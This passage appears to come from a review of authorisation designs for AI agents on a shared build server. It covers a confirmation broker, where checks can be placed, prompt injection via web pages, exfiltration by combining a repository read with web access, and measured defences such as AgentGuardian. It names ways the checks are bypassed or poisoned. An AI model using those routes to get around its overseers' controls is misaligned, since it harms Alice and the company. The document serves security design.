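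1. Alice starts a task and confirms it on her phone. The broker records her account, the agent account working for her, the approved program and the actions the task may include.
2. The agent requests the deployment of one build to one destination.
3. The broker gets the caller's account and program from the operating system and compares them with its record.
4. It checks that the agent session is still open and has not used up its permitted number of actions.
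5. It compares the build and destination with rules that the agent can't edit.
6. Because a deployment is hard to reverse, the broker sends the details to Alice's phone and waits for her answer.
7. It uses the cloud login itself, returns only the result to the agent, and sends a record to a log on another machine.

Without the phone confirmation in step 1, malware running under Alice's account could open its own session. The agent also needs a credential to contact the broker, and that credential could end up giving access to everything the broker controls. The review proposes that the credential prove only which program is running, and that the broker grant permission for each action after checking the request.

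The broker should be small enough to inspect thoroughly, since everything depends on it. It should check the caller before decrypting anything, unlike Chrome's elevation service, and accept only a short list of fixed actions.

Deployments suit a broker because a few details fully describe each one. Browsing is harder to control. The broker could fill in a password without revealing it, as 1Password does for Claude, but once the agent is logged in, it can do anything on the site that Alice can. Giving the agent its own accounts on those websites, with fewer permissions, would be safer.

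The review compares six places to put a check. A check closer to the model has more information about the task, but one closer to the resource is harder to bypass. The table applies the review's analysis to the build server.

| Where the check runs | What it could miss |
|---|---|
| Beside the model | A program that connects directly to the plugin |
| In the host application | Requests from a different host application |
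| In a wrapper around the tool | Hidden side effects, such as a test that contacts another machine |
| In the tool's server or a gateway, such as the broker | The purpose of the task, and whether a web page prompted the request |
| In an operating system sandbox | Whether a permitted connection serves Alice's purpose |
| In the cloud service | Which person or program is behind the login |

The large cloud providers already let customers restrict which types of action an agent's identity may take. According to the review, the service still doesn't receive the task or the permission a person gave for it, so it can't replace the broker on its own.

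The host application could cover some of what the broker misses by reporting what the agent has read. The review suggests that an agent should lose its permission to make changes after reading untrusted content, until someone authorises it again. If Alice approved a deployment and her agent then opened a web page, the agent would need a new approval before deploying. The broker would have to trust the host application to report those pages accurately.

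Combinations of actions are also difficult to limit. Reading the private repository and opening a website may each be acceptable, but an agent that does both can send the code outside the company. The review describes this as one of the main unsolved problems.

Adding the broker, a separate agent account and contained tests would not change the counts in the grid's last column, but it would make them more realistic, because malware running under Alice's account could no longer take the cloud login from the plugin's memory and Bob's malicious test would no longer run as Alice. The administrator could still use all four capabilities, or three if the cloud provider required its own confirmation.

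### Measured results

In *AgentGuardian*, Abaev, Klimov and colleagues (2026) tested a system that records an agent's normal work during a trial period, then permits only tool calls that have similar inputs and follow a recorded sequence. On the build server, it might learn that deployments follow test runs, and block a deployment that came straight after a visit to a web page. In tests on two applications, the researchers found that the system detected malicious inputs while preserving normal work.

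The method relies on a trial period without attacks, which is hard to guarantee on a shared machine. If malware were already giving the agent tasks, the system could learn to treat them as normal. The checks also run inside the agent's own software, so a program that connects directly to the plugin would bypass them.

Some evidence supports other parts of the design. Abaev and colleagues cite earlier work in which strict rules for tool calls brought the attack success rate close to zero. ScopeGate and the sandbox that Huang and colleagues used also stopped the attacks in their tests.

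The counts for Alice's build server come from reasoning about each design, not from experiments. The tests of ScopeGate and the sandbox did not include a hostile program on the same computer, and AgentGuardian's threat model covers only prompt injection. Microsoft's June announcement of MXC included no figures for how many attacks MXC stops.

To measure them, researchers would have to test the complete design against each kind of attacker on a real shared machine. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends recording wrongly refused requests, delays and the number of approvals as well as the attacks prevented. People would probably soon turn off a broker that blocked half the nightly builds, even if it stopped every attack.
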